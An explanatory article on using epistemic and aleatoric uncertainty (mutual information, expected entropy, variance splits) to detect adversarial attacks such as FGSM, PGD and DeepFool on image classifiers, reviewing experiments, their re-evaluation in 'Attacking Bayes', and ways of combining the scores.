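# Combining epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty to detect adversarial attacks on neural networks

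## What are epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, and how are they measured?

A neural network that classifies images takes in pixel values and outputs a probability for each class. It does this for every input, including adversarial examples, which are inputs slightly altered on purpose so that the network misclassifies them. Some defences try to make networks harder to fool. Others leave the network unchanged and try to detect the altered inputs, so that a system can reject them or pass them to a person.

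In *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, Smith and Gal (2018) describe the hypothesis behind using uncertainty to detect attacks. They hypothesize that adversarial images lie away from the natural images a network learned from, in regions where its output is unconstrained extrapolation. If so, a good measure of the network's uncertainty should be higher there. But a network can be uncertain because it lacks knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) or because the input is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty), and an attack may not affect both in the same way. This is why researchers are interested in measuring the two separately and then combining the measurements to decide whether an input is adversarial.

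### The attacks

Most attacks work within a perturbation budget (ε), the largest change they may make to an input, measured by a chosen norm. The L∞ norm, or max norm, measures the largest change to any single pixel, while the L2 norm measures the length of the whole change, treated as a vector.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attribute the success of small adversarial changes to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. A linear unit multiplies each of its n inputs by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum shifts by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight. The shift therefore grows with the number of inputs, even if the limit on the change to each input stays the same. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight size of 0.01 and a change of 1/255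 per input (one step on the scale of an 8-bit image), the sum shifts by almost 6.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, applies this reasoning to a whole network. It computes the gradient of the training loss J with respect to the input x and takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here θ is the network's weights and y is the true label. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), reproduces the best-known result, in which a network classifies a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after one such step. FGSM includes no check on where the step ends, and with a large budget it can end far inside the wrong class. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1 and fooled one network on 89.4% of the altered images. Its average confidence on them was 97.6%.

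The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats the FGSM step at a small size and clips the result after each step to within ε of the original. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) introduced it with steps of one pixel value and min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) iterations. For ε = 8, this gives 10 iterations, enough to reach the edge of the permitted region. BIM has two variants, and the difference matters a good deal for detection. Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2021), in *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning*, describe BIM-A, which stops as soon as the label changes, and BIM-B, which runs all its iterations and pushes the input further past the decision boundary (the set of points where the two leading classes tie). They used BIM-B, reasoning that attackers mostly prefer confident errors.

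Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a similar attack. It starts from a random point within the perturbation budget and projects the input back into the permitted region after each step. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), which introduced PGD, treats the attack as the inner part of a training problem, where the attack finds the change that raises the loss most and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss at that point. This objective gives no reason to stop at the decision boundary, so PGD in its usual form continues past it to inputs that the network misclassifies with high confidence.

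*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The algorithm approximates the classifier by a linear one around the current point, moves to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Because this often ends exactly on the boundary, the algorithm multiplies the final change by 1.02 to cross it. On GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, the average change was 0.19% of the image's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for FGSM with ε set just high enough to fool the network on 90% of images.

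The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW) also searches for a small change. It uses gradient descent to minimize the size of the change plus a penalty that falls to zero once the wrong class leads by a chosen margin. With a margin of zero, a common default, the attack ends just past the decision boundary, while a larger margin produces high-confidence misclassifications. AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and keep increasing the loss, one seeks a minimal change as DeepFool does, and one uses random search without gradients. Results against AutoAttack therefore mix inputs near the boundary with inputs far beyond it.

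### Lack of knowledge and ambiguity

Epistemic uncertainty is the part of uncertainty that more information could reduce, and aleatoric uncertainty is the part that would remain. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference by asking whether a coin will land heads or tails and whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means head or tail. A person who speaks no Swahili may be equally unsure about both, but could look up the word in a dictionary, while studying a fair coin further would not help them predict the toss.

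A handwritten digit halfway between a 1 and a 7 has aleatoric uncertainty, because the best possible prediction is split between the two no matter how many digits the classifier has seen. An image unlike anything in the training set has epistemic uncertainty, because different network weights that fit the training data equally well may classify it differently.

What counts as irreducible depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when the data record one feature and come apart completely when the data record a second. The overlap is aleatoric for a learner restricted to one feature, yet a further measurement would resolve it. For a classifier with a fixed input format the convention is to hold the features constant and ask what more training data could do. (Whether the usual scores keep the two kinds apart in practice is a matter of dispute.)

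Epistemic uncertainty has more than one source. The family of functions that the designer chose may not contain the right one, or training may not have found the best function in that family. Tuna and colleagues disregard the first source for deep networks, because a large enough network can approximate any target function. As Goodfellow and colleagues point out, however, this does not guarantee that training will find that approximation. So in this literature, "epistemic" nearly always means uncertainty about the weights.

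A single ordinary network cannot represent epistemic uncertainty. Its final layer outputs probabilities, which can reflect ambiguity in the data but do not show how much the predictions would differ under another equally good set of weights. Measuring epistemic uncertainty requires several plausible models or some substitute for them.

### The entropy split

Suppose that T models each give a probability vector for the same input: p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_T. Let p̄ be their average. The entropy of a vector p over classes c is

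H(p) = −Σ p(c) log p(c)

and it is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the classes share it equally. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with logarithms to base 2, which Hüllermeier and Waegeman use, the unit is the bit. For two classes the maximum is 0.693 nats, or one bit.

The predictive entropy, H(p̄), is the entropy of the averaged prediction and serves as the measure of total uncertainty. The expected entropy takes the same ingredients in the other order: compute each model's entropy, then average. Within any one model the weights are fixed, so uncertainty about the weights cannot contribute, and what remains serves as the measure of aleatoric uncertainty. The difference between them is the mutual information:

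mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/T) Σ H(pₜ)

or, rearranged, predictive entropy = expected entropy + mutual information.

Averaging different probability vectors spreads the probability out, so the difference is never negative, and it is zero only when all the models give the same vector. The name comes from information theory, where the quantity is how much one would expect to learn about the weights from the true label of this input. The label can help distinguish between plausible weights only if they give different predictions.

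This split is still standard. *Accelerated Execution of Bayesian Neural Networks using a Single Probabilistic Forward Pass* (2025) lists the same two measures as the common estimates for classification, but calls the aleatoric one "softmax entropy". This name can mislead, because other papers use it for the entropy of one ordinary network's output.

Two models and two classes are enough to show how the split behaves.

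| Outputs of the two models | Average | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5/0.5 and 0.5/0.5 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95/0.05 and 0.05/0.95 | 0.5/0.5 | 0.693 | 0.199 | 0.495 |
| 0.99/0.01 and 0.99/0.01 | 0.99/0.01 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |

(Entropies in nats, rounded.)

When both models give even odds, the entire predictive entropy of 0.693 nats is aleatoric, because both predictions indicate that the input is ambiguous. When each model is confident of a different class, the average is again even odds and the predictive entropy is again 0.693 nats. Total entropy alone therefore cannot distinguish the ambiguous digit from the unfamiliar image, but its two components can. For the unfamiliar image, about 0.495 nats are epistemic and come from disagreement between the models, while only 0.199 nats are aleatoric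 and come from uncertainty within each model's prediction.

When both models give 0.99 to the same class, every score is close to zero. The calculation does not use the true label, so the scores are the same whether that class is right or wrong. An attack can therefore produce low scores by making all the models confident in the same wrong class. Smith and Gal observe that attacks tend to do this as a side effect of their objective, because raising the probability of a wrong class eventually lowers the entropy. Mutual information, the epistemic part, is also low in this case because it cannot exceed the predictive entropy, which is 0.056 nats here.

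On inputs that are not attacks, the two scores differ as their definitions imply. Smith and Gal blended pairs of MNIST digits from different classes. Blending the pixels directly gives an overlapping image unlike any real digit. Blending in the compressed space of an autoencoder, a network that learns to reconstruct its inputs from a short code, gives a plausible but ambiguous digit. Predictive entropy rose midway between the two digits for both kinds of blend. Mutual information peaked for the pixel blends but stayed roughly flat for the ambiguous digits. A detector that relied on predictive entropy would therefore raise false alarms on unclear handwriting that no one had tampered with.

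### The variance split

*Uncertainty quantification using Bayesian neural networks in classification* (Won, Paik and colleagues, 2019) introduced another split, which uses variance instead of entropy. Later papers usually cite it under the name of co-author Yongchan Kwon. For an outcome with two values, if model t gives probability pₜ to a class, the variance of the outcome under that model is pₜ(1 − pₜ). The aleatoric part is the average of this variance over the models. The epistemic part is the average of (pₜ − p̄)², where p̄ is the mean of the models' probabilities. The two parts add up to p̄(1 − p̄), the variance of the outcome under the averaged prediction. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (2020) gives this two-class version.

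With more classes each part becomes a matrix. *Uncertainty quantification of molecular property prediction using Bayesian neural network models* (2019) gives the estimator, in which pₜ is a column vector and diag(pₜ) is a matrix with its entries along the diagonal:

aleatoric = (1/T) Σ [diag(pₜ) − pₜpₜᵀ]

epistemic = (1/T) Σ (pₜ − p̄)(pₜ − p̄)ᵀ

Tuna and colleagues get a single number for each part by averaging the diagonal entries, which are the variances of the individual classes. They chose this method over an earlier one, in which the network predicts a variance alongside its usual output, because standard attack algorithms are designed for networks with only one output.

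The results for the three cases are much the same as before. Two models at even odds give an aleatoric variance of 0.25 and an epistemic variance of 0. Two confident models that disagree give the same total of 0.25, but 0.0475 of it is aleatoric and 0.2025 is epistemic. Two models that agree at 0.99 give an aleatoric variance of 0.0099 and an epistemic variance of 0.

Smith and Gal argue that the variance of the models' outputs can approximate mutual information because it is, up to a constant, the leading term in a series expansion of the logarithm. With two classes, if two models give one class probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the variances summed over both classes come to 0.020 and the mutual information to 0.020 nats. For probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, they are 0.405 and 0.495. But if the models agree on the class, with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.97, the summed variance is 0.0002 and the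 mutual information is 0.0027, more than ten times as much. The two scores can therefore rank inputs differently among confident predictions, and a threshold or weight fitted for one does not transfer to the other.

### Where the models come from

In principle, the models should be draws from the posterior, the probability distribution over weights given the training data. Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a modern network, so detectors rely on approximations.

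Monte Carlo dropout requires the least computation of these methods. Dropout switches off random units during training to prevent overfitting. Practitioners normally turn it off afterwards, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on. The same input goes through the network T times, with a different random set of units switched off each time, and each pass counts as one sample of a plausible model. The justification is that training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference over the weights. Smith and Gal used 20 passes in their main experiment, and Tuna and colleagues used 50. Using few passes underestimates disagreement on average, and with a single pass the estimate of mutual information is always zero.

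How much the dropout samples vary also depends on which layers use dropout. For their main experiment, Smith and Gal took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its convolutional layers fixed, and applied dropout only to the layers they retrained. Every pass therefore used the same image features, and the samples could differ only in how the retrained layers processed them.

An ensemble trains several networks separately from different random starting points and treats each as a sample. Training it takes several times as much computation, but its members can reach quite different solutions, whereas dropout tends to explore solutions close to a single one. Smith and Gal found regions, which they call holes, where images were close to nonsense but a dropout network trained on MNIST was still confident, in one case classifying the image as a 2. Pooling the passes of a small ensemble of dropout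 networks filled some of the holes. They add that even then, the ensemble is not guaranteed to represent the posterior faithfully. Their evidence is a set of maps of a two-dimensional code for digits, so it illustrates the weakness but doesn't measure how often attacks exploit it.

Some networks avoid sampling altogether and output an amount of evidence for each class, from which one pass yields a measure of each uncertainty.

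### From a score to a detector

Any of these scores can be turned into a detector by choosing a threshold and flagging every input that scores above it. The false alarm rate is the share of clean inputs flagged. A designer can set this rate without having seen any attack, by scoring a large set of clean inputs and placing the threshold so that, say, 5% of them score above it. The detection rate is then the share of attacked inputs that score above the same threshold.

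If 100 of every 100,000 inputs are attacks, a detector with a 5% false positive rate will flag 4,995 clean inputs. Even if it catches 90 of the attacks, fewer than 2% of its alarms will be genuine.

Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots one against the other as the threshold varies. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, so 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance. Most papers on the subject report the AUROC because it doesn't require choosing a threshold. But because it covers all thresholds, it includes false alarm rates too high for any working system, which can make a detector look better than it would be in practice.

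An AUROC also depends on which images count as positives and which as negatives. Tuna and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly, and included copies with random noise among the negatives, so their detector had to distinguish adversarial changes from random noise. Smith and Gal also counted noisy images as negatives. They reported results both with and without the attacks that failed to change the label. Single-step attacks on their classifier of cats and dogs succeeded only about half the time.

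An AUROC below 0.5 is also informative. Against BIM at the smaller of two budgets, the mutual information of that classifier under dropout had an AUROC of 0.728. Its predictive entropy had an AUROC of 0.071, which means that the clean image had the higher entropy in about 93% of pairs. Flagging low entropy instead of high would raise the AUROC to 0.929 for this attack, but it would miss the inputs that DeepFool leaves beside the decision boundary, where entropy is near its peak.

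## How does an attack change each kind of uncertainty?

Researchers first expected attacks to raise uncertainty. If an attack moves an image outside the region of natural images (often called the data manifold), plausible models should disagree about it and mutual information should rise.

Early experiments on MNIST seemed to confirm this. In *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences* (2017), Li and Gal attacked dropout networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units and distinguished the attacked digits from clean ones by their predictive entropy. In *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning* (2017), Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae compared several Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights instead of a single setting. The networks' uncertainty about attacked images was much like their uncertainty about images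 with random noise.

*Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (Gal and Smith, 2018) proves this expectation for idealised models. An idealised model here fits its training data perfectly and meets two conditions. Its output stays the same under every transformation that leaves the data distribution unchanged, such as a small shift of a digit, and its predictions have low confidence far from all training points and their transformed copies. Such a model has no adversarial examples. Its output is continuous, so it cannot go from confidently predicting one class to confidently predicting another within a small neighbourhood of a training point, and outside those neighbourhoods the second condition prevents confident predictions. The proof also assumes that no training input has two different labels.

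The first condition is needed because an attack can succeed without leaving the data manifold. Gal and Smith discuss an experiment with two concentric spheres, one for each class. After a network was trained on 50 million random points, an attack could still find points on the spheres that it misclassified. Measuring their distance from the data would not have revealed anything unusual. Gal and Smith's own experiment with digits fits the hypothesis better. They built a synthetic version of MNIST for which they could calculate the probability of any image, and sampled network weights by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which approximates the posterior very closely but is too slow for large networks. Epistemic uncertainty rose as the density of the data fell, and the attacked images lay in regions of low density. The theorem does not cover practical detectors, because they use dropout or other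 rough approximations.

### Why Smith and Gal preferred mutual information

Mutual information and predictive entropy should both rise far from the data, but predictive entropy also causes false alarms on ambiguous images, as the blended digits showed. Smith and Gal suspect that earlier work missed these false alarms because its test sets contained too few ambiguous images. On their two-dimensional map of digits, predictive entropy was high along the borders between classes, where mutual information was low.

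Other researchers had used the variance of the dropout outputs instead, with some success, and Smith and Gal wanted to explain why it worked. Their derivation starts from mutual information written out class by class:

mutual information = Σ_c [ (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c) log pₜ(c) − p̄(c) log p̄(c) ]

The first term of the Taylor series for log p around p = 1 is p − 1. Putting this in place of each logarithm turns p log p into p² − p. The linear terms then cancel, because the average of pₜ(c) over the models is p̄(c), and what remains is

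Σ_c [ (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(c)² − p̄(c)² ]

This is the variance of the models' outputs, summed over the classes. If mutual information is the right score for detecting attacks, the variance should do nearly as well. But p² − p is a poor approximation to p log p when p is small (at p = 0.01, they are −0.0099 and −0.046), so the two scores diverge on the confident predictions that many attacks produce.

### Why a confident attack lowers both scores

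With two classes, predictive entropy peaks at the decision boundary and falls again as the wrong class takes over, so whether an attacked image ends up with more or less entropy than the original depends on where the attack stops. (Tuna and colleagues distinguish a low-confidence from a high-confidence range, and their results belong with the question of how much combining helps.)

Mutual information cannot exceed predictive entropy, because it equals predictive entropy minus a quantity that is never negative. If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 0.999, mutual information is at most 0.008 nats. An attacker can therefore keep mutual information low by making the averaged prediction confident, without knowing how the models disagree. Smith and Gal point out that the same inequality prevents the averaged prediction from having low entropy when the models disagree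 strongly.

Recent work on ordinary classifiers often finds low-entropy outputs under attack and treats them as typical. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compares image classifiers trained by supervised learning with classifiers trained by reinforcement learning. Under attack, the supervised networks tended to give outputs like 0.01, 0.01 and 0.98, with the 0.98 on a wrong class. The reinforcement-learning networks gave flatter outputs, such as 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. The paper attributes this to their smaller and less stable gradients, which meant that each step of the attack raised the wrong class's probability by less. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) builds a defence on the assumption that adversarial examples have low entropy.

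*Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (Lu, Tao et al., 2025) reports the same effect in CLIP, a model that classifies an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the classes. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, CLIP's uncertainty was lower for images attacked with AutoAttack or CW than for clean images, even with an attack budget of only 1/255. The same trend appeared on several other datasets.

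However, mutual information can rise even when an attack lowers predictive entropy. Suppose two models both give a clean photograph probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 for two classes. Predictive entropy is 0.611 nats, and mutual information is zero because the models agree. After an attack, one model gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 and the other gives it 0.91. Predictive entropy falls to 0.199 nats, but mutual information rises to 0.019 nats. A detector based on epistemic uncertainty could flag this input while one based on total uncertainty missed it.

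Dropout makes such cases harder to exploit, because it misses some of the disagreement that the full posterior would show. Smith and Gal's map contains the holes where a dropout network is confident about nonsense, and also large regions far from any training data where predictive entropy is high and mutual information is low. They attribute the gaps to the approximation method, which heavily penalizes giving probability to weights that are unlikely under the posterior. In their other paper, they developed a gradient-free attack that searches dropout networks for such holes.

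### The cats-and-dogs experiment

Defences that work on MNIST often fail on richer images, so Smith and Gal repeated their comparison on photographs of cats and dogs, using the partly retrained ImageNet network described in the previous section. The attacks were BIM, a single-step fast gradient method (FGM), and the momentum iterative method (MIM), a relative of BIM that carries part of each step into the next. The perturbation budgets were 5 and 10 under the max norm, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. The attacker had full access to the network but did not try to evade a detector. The table's three middle columns give the AUROC for telling attacked images from a mixture of clean and noisy ones.

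| Attack and budget | Entropy, dropout off | Predictive entropy, dropout on | Mutual information | Attacks that changed the label, dropout on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM, 5 | 0.322 | 0.071 | 0.728 | 90.0% |
| FGM, 5 | 0.439 | 0.426 | 0.557 | 56.3% |
| MIM, 5 | 0.347 | 0.048 | 0.657 | 91.7% |
| BIM, 10 | 0.302 | 0.069 | 0.708 | 91.7% |
| FGM, 10 | 0.502 | 0.480 | 0.529 | 54.7% |
| MIM, 10 | 0.350 | 0.053 | 0.661 | 90.7% |

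Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information gave a useful AUROC. They took the very low AUROC for predictive entropy to mean that many natural photographs were ambiguous to the network, which classified the attacked ones with more confidence. Excluding attacks that failed to change the label made little difference for BIM and MIM, but for FGM it lowered the AUROC of mutual information to about chance (0.497 and 0.491).

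Even at face value, these are modest results. If the scores of attacked and unattacked images followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.728 would mean catching about 22% of attacks at a 5% false alarm rate. The experiment also gives little support to Smith and Gal's wider conclusion that dropout makes a network harder to attack. BIM with a budget of 5 changed the label 75.7% of the time with dropout off and 90.0% of the time with it on. (They do note that dropout lowered this network's accuracy, possibly because of how they had retrained it.)

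### The re-evaluation in *Attacking Bayes*

Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, went through the code that Smith and Gal had published and found three errors.

The first problem concerned batch normalization, a type of layer that rescales its inputs. The layer uses the mean and spread of the current batch during training and should switch to fixed values afterwards. The code left it in training mode and evaluated clean, noisy and attacked images separately. The network's output could then depend on which group an image came from, which gave the detector information it would not have in real use.

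The second error corrupted the noisy images. Their pixel values ran from 0 to 255, but the code clipped them to between 0 and 1. This erased most of the content and left the images nearly alike, and the network's epistemic uncertainty about them was very small. Noisy images counted as negatives, so their low scores raised the AUROC of mutual information. If half the negatives were corrupted and always scored below the attacked images, a measure that could not separate clean from attacked images at all would still reach an AUROC of 0.75. This error cannot fully explain Smith and Gal's figures, because the AUROC for FGM was close to 0.5 with the same kind of negatives.

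The third error weakened the attacks. A softmax function turns a network's raw outputs, called logits, into probabilities. The network already applied a softmax, and the attack software applied another. A second softmax turns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 into 0.73 and 0.27, so the attack used probabilities that understated the network's confidence.

After correcting the errors, Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy. The detector rejects the most uncertain share of a mixture of clean and attacked images, and selective accuracy is the network's accuracy on the rest. If the detector works, accuracy rises as it rejects more images. In this test, accuracy stayed flat or fell, even under the original 10-step attack, and epistemic uncertainty did no better than total uncertainty. With 40 steps, the detector rejected even more clean images while keeping attacked ones. A stronger attack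 that also targeted uncertainty reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and still fooled the detector.

Feng and colleagues give no corrected figure to compare with 0.728 because they consider selective accuracy and AUROC incomparable. Their result removes the evidence that mutual information detected the attacks, but does not establish what AUROC mutual information would have achieved in a sound experiment.

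They also ran new tests on other datasets, with budgets of 0.3 for MNIST, 0.1 for FashionMNIST (small images of clothing) and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. Half the images were clean and half attacked. The summary score is selective accuracy averaged over rejection rates from 0% to 99%. If the network classifies every clean image correctly and every attacked one wrongly, a perfect detector scores 87.5%, random rejection 50%, and a detector that always rejects clean images first 12.5%. (Scores under FGSM can exceed 87.5%, because that attack leaves some images correctly classified.)

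| Dataset and source of the models | FGSM | PGD | Attack that also targets uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 86.7% | 63.2% | 60.2% |
| MNIST, dropout | 83.3% | 24.6% | 27.3% |
| FashionMNIST, HMC | 76.2% | 47.7% | 41.3% |
| FashionMNIST, dropout | 75.3% | 31.9% | 28.9% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 77.0% | 22.9% | 19.7% |

Even ordinary PGD, which is designed only to cause wrong predictions, made dropout worse than random rejection on all three datasets. HMC did better, staying above 50% on MNIST, so a closer approximation to the posterior seems to preserve some signal. However, Feng and colleagues could run HMC only on a network of about 100,000 parameters. These tests all used total uncertainty, because the corrected cats-and-dogs experiment had shown no advantage for the epistemic part. They therefore provide little evidence about mutual information on its own, and none about detectors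 that weigh the two parts against each other.

FGSM was too weak to push uncertainty below its level on clean images, which helps explain the early optimism. Feng and colleagues note that Rawat and colleagues had tested only FGSM, and only on MNIST.

Some papers still report that attacks raise uncertainty, including stronger attacks. *Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) finds that epistemic uncertainty, measured with dropout, rises sharply under FGSM, BIM and PGD in a classifier of facial attributes. In an example from *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025), a network classified an image correctly with an uncertainty of 0.222. Under both FGSM and PGD, it misclassified the image with much higher uncertainty, and the effect was stronger for PGD.

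These findings are consistent with the low-entropy results, since uncertainty can rise if an attack ends near a boundary or works on only some dropout samples. But how many attacks a detector would catch depends on how much the scores of clean and attacked images overlap, which can't be determined from an increase in the average or in a few examples.

### What happens to confidence under ordinary PGD

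Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, measured how strongly an attack can reverse a confidence score. They compared softmax confidence, the highest probability in one network's output, with a score for how well a prediction survives harmless changes to the image. To compute the second score, they altered each image in six ways: a rotation of 2°, slightly more brightness, slightly more contrast, faint noise, slight blur and JPEG compression. The score gives equal weight to the share of altered copies that keep the original label and one minus the average change in confidence. Like mutual information, it measures disagreement, but it varies the input rather than the network's weights, so it is not strictly a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

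The experiment used 10 steps of PGD to attack 14 publicly released CIFAR-10 networks, without optimizing the attack to evade the detector. Each run used 500 test images. The table gives the AUROC for separating clean from attacked images when low confidence, low consistency or unusual features count as signs of attack.

| Score | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
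| Consistency, all six changes | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Consistency, faint noise only | 0.583 | 0.224 | 0.061 |
| Distance of internal features from training data | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Movement of internal features under the six changes | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

The consistency score beat softmax confidence in all 42 runs at every budget, as Kalita and Singh had predicted. Its performance depended heavily on the choice of changes, and with faint noise alone it failed almost as badly as confidence did at the largest budget. Measuring the same six changes in the network's internal features worked better than measuring them in its predictions.

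At ε = 8/255, a detector that flags only low confidence has an AUROC of 0.023, which is much worse than random guessing. The ROC curve never falls as the false alarm rate rises, so its area is at least 0.95 times the detection rate at a 5% false alarm rate. The detector can therefore catch at most 2.4% of attacks at that rate, while flagging 5% of inputs at random would catch about 5%. A larger attack budget also makes this detector weaker, even though it lets the attacker change the image more.

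Flagging high confidence instead would raise the AUROCs to 0.630, 0.895 and 0.977, the last of which is better than any other score in the table. But it would miss attacks that stop close to the decision boundary. Flagging both very low and very high confidence could catch both kinds of attack, but it would also raise more false alarms on ambiguous or very easy clean images. It would still miss attacks that end at an ordinary level of confidence, so it makes sense to look for a second score that doesn't just rise and fall with the first.

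Kalita and Singh also analyse when consistency can be such a second score. They prove that a change to the image can alter the predicted label only if

γ ≤ √2 · ‖Δ‖

where γ is the gap between the two largest logits on the unaltered image and ‖Δ‖ is the length of the shift that the change causes in the whole vector of logits. The network's ordinary output already contains γ. Consistency can therefore add information only if correct and incorrect predictions with the same output respond differently to the changes.

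On clean images, the size of the shift barely separated correct from incorrect predictions among images with similar gaps (AUROC 0.515). The consistency score was also worse than softmax confidence at finding ordinary errors for every family of models, with an average AUROC of 0.819 against 0.876 for one group of 16 networks. The shift is more informative under attack because the attack artificially inflates γ. Blur or compression can undo part of the attack, and the resulting shift reveals a weakness that the original output hid.

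### Attacks that take uncertainty into account

Most of the results so far come from attackers who ignored the detector. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) studied attacks on uncertainty itself in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*. A Bayesian neural network's uncertainty varies too irregularly to attack conveniently, so they used a Gaussian process classifier, a smoother Bayesian model, as a stand-in. They found that confidence and uncertainty can both look normal while the prediction is wrong.

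Attackers may also want to raise uncertainty. *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) describes attacks on a Bayesian network that was meant to use high predictive entropy to recognize inputs unlike its training data. Raising the entropy of ordinary MNIST digits was easy and made the network nearly useless for this purpose. Lowering the entropy of unfamiliar images from another dataset was possible but harder. If a detector flags high uncertainty, an attacker who raises entropy would cause many false alarms without having to make the network misclassify anything.

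Kalita and Singh tested their consistency score against an adaptive attack on four of the networks. When the attack put heavy weight on evasion, the score's AUROC fell to 0.09 at ε = 4/255 and 0.05 at ε = 8/255. The share of attacks that changed the prediction also fell, from 98% to 6% at the smaller ε and from 100% to 9% at the larger. The networks therefore still classified most of the attacked images as before, and the AUROC of 0.09 mainly reflects how stable those harmless images were. On the attacked images, the consistency score still ranked wrong predictions below correct ones with an AUROC of 0.86 at the smaller ε and 0.82 at the larger, compared with 0.50 and 0.43 for softmax confidence.

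An attack that puts less weight on evasion is a greater practical concern. It succeeded 70% of the time at ε = 4/255 and 86% at ε = 8/255, and it lowered the consistency score's AUROC to 0.67 at both budgets. Kalita and Singh tried only one form of adaptive attack, with 20 steps, and caution that a stronger one might evade the detector without lowering its own success rate as much.

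## How can several uncertainty scores be combined into one decision?

High uncertainty can reveal an attack that leaves an input near the decision boundary, while unusually low uncertainty can reveal one that pushes the input far past it. A combined detector uses two or more scores to decide whether to accept or flag each input. Some rules for combining the scores can be set up with clean inputs alone, while others also need labelled examples of attacks.

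### Adding the scores

A weighted sum of the aleatoric and epistemic parts has the form

score = α · mutual information + (1 − α) · expected entropy

where α is between 0 and 1. With equal weights (α = 0.5), the score is half the predictive entropy, because mutual information and expected entropy add up to predictive entropy by definition. Halving every score leaves their order unchanged, so this detector has exactly the same ROC curve as predictive entropy alone.

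Unequal weights can distinguish inputs that have the same predictive entropy. The ambiguous input and the one that divided two confident models both had a predictive entropy of 0.693 nats, so equal weights give both a score of 0.347. With α = 0.7, the ambiguous input scores 0.208 and the other scores 0.406.

A designer can set the threshold on clean inputs, but choosing α requires examples of what the detector should catch. *Enhancing the Reliability of Medical AI through Expert-guided Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) tested a range of α values on medical tasks without adversarial attacks. The best α was usually between 0.6 and 0.8 but depended on the task and dataset. Compared with equal weights, the best α improved results by at most 7% for segmentation (outlining regions of an image) and 2% for classification. Dropping the aleatoric part (α = 1) did more harm than weighting the two parts equally,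 and α = 0.9 performed up to twice as well as α = 1.

Detecting an attack can require a much more extreme weight. In the earlier example of an attack that lowers predictive entropy but raises mutual information, expected entropy falls by 0.432 nats while mutual information rises by only 0.019. The weighted sum therefore rises only if the weight on mutual information is more than 22 times the weight on expected entropy (α above about 0.96). The weight must be this large largely because mutual information usually varies over a smaller range than expected entropy.

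Standardising the scores puts them on a common scale. The designer subtracts each score's mean on clean inputs and divides by its standard deviation, so a value of 2 is two standard deviations above the clean average. Adding the standardised scores with equal weights no longer gives predictive entropy. But any sum with positive weights is still low when both scores are low, so it misses attacks that make all the models confident in the same wrong class.

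### Dividing epistemic by aleatoric uncertainty

*Finding novelty with uncertainty* (Reinhold, He and colleagues, 2020) divides epistemic by aleatoric uncertainty and calls the result "scibilic" uncertainty, from the Latin for "knowable". To find abnormal regions in brain scans, the researchers trained a network on healthy scans to predict a magnetic resonance image from a CT image. Epistemic uncertainty should be high in abnormal regions, but it can also be high where the data are hard to predict. Dividing by aleatoric uncertainty reduces the score in these hard-to-predict regions.

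The ratio needs a threshold but no fitted weights. Reinhold and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.15 because it worked best on 25 test images, which they made by inserting empty cubes into scans of five healthy people. They also tried the ratio on one patient with a real abnormality, but had no expert outline to check the result against.

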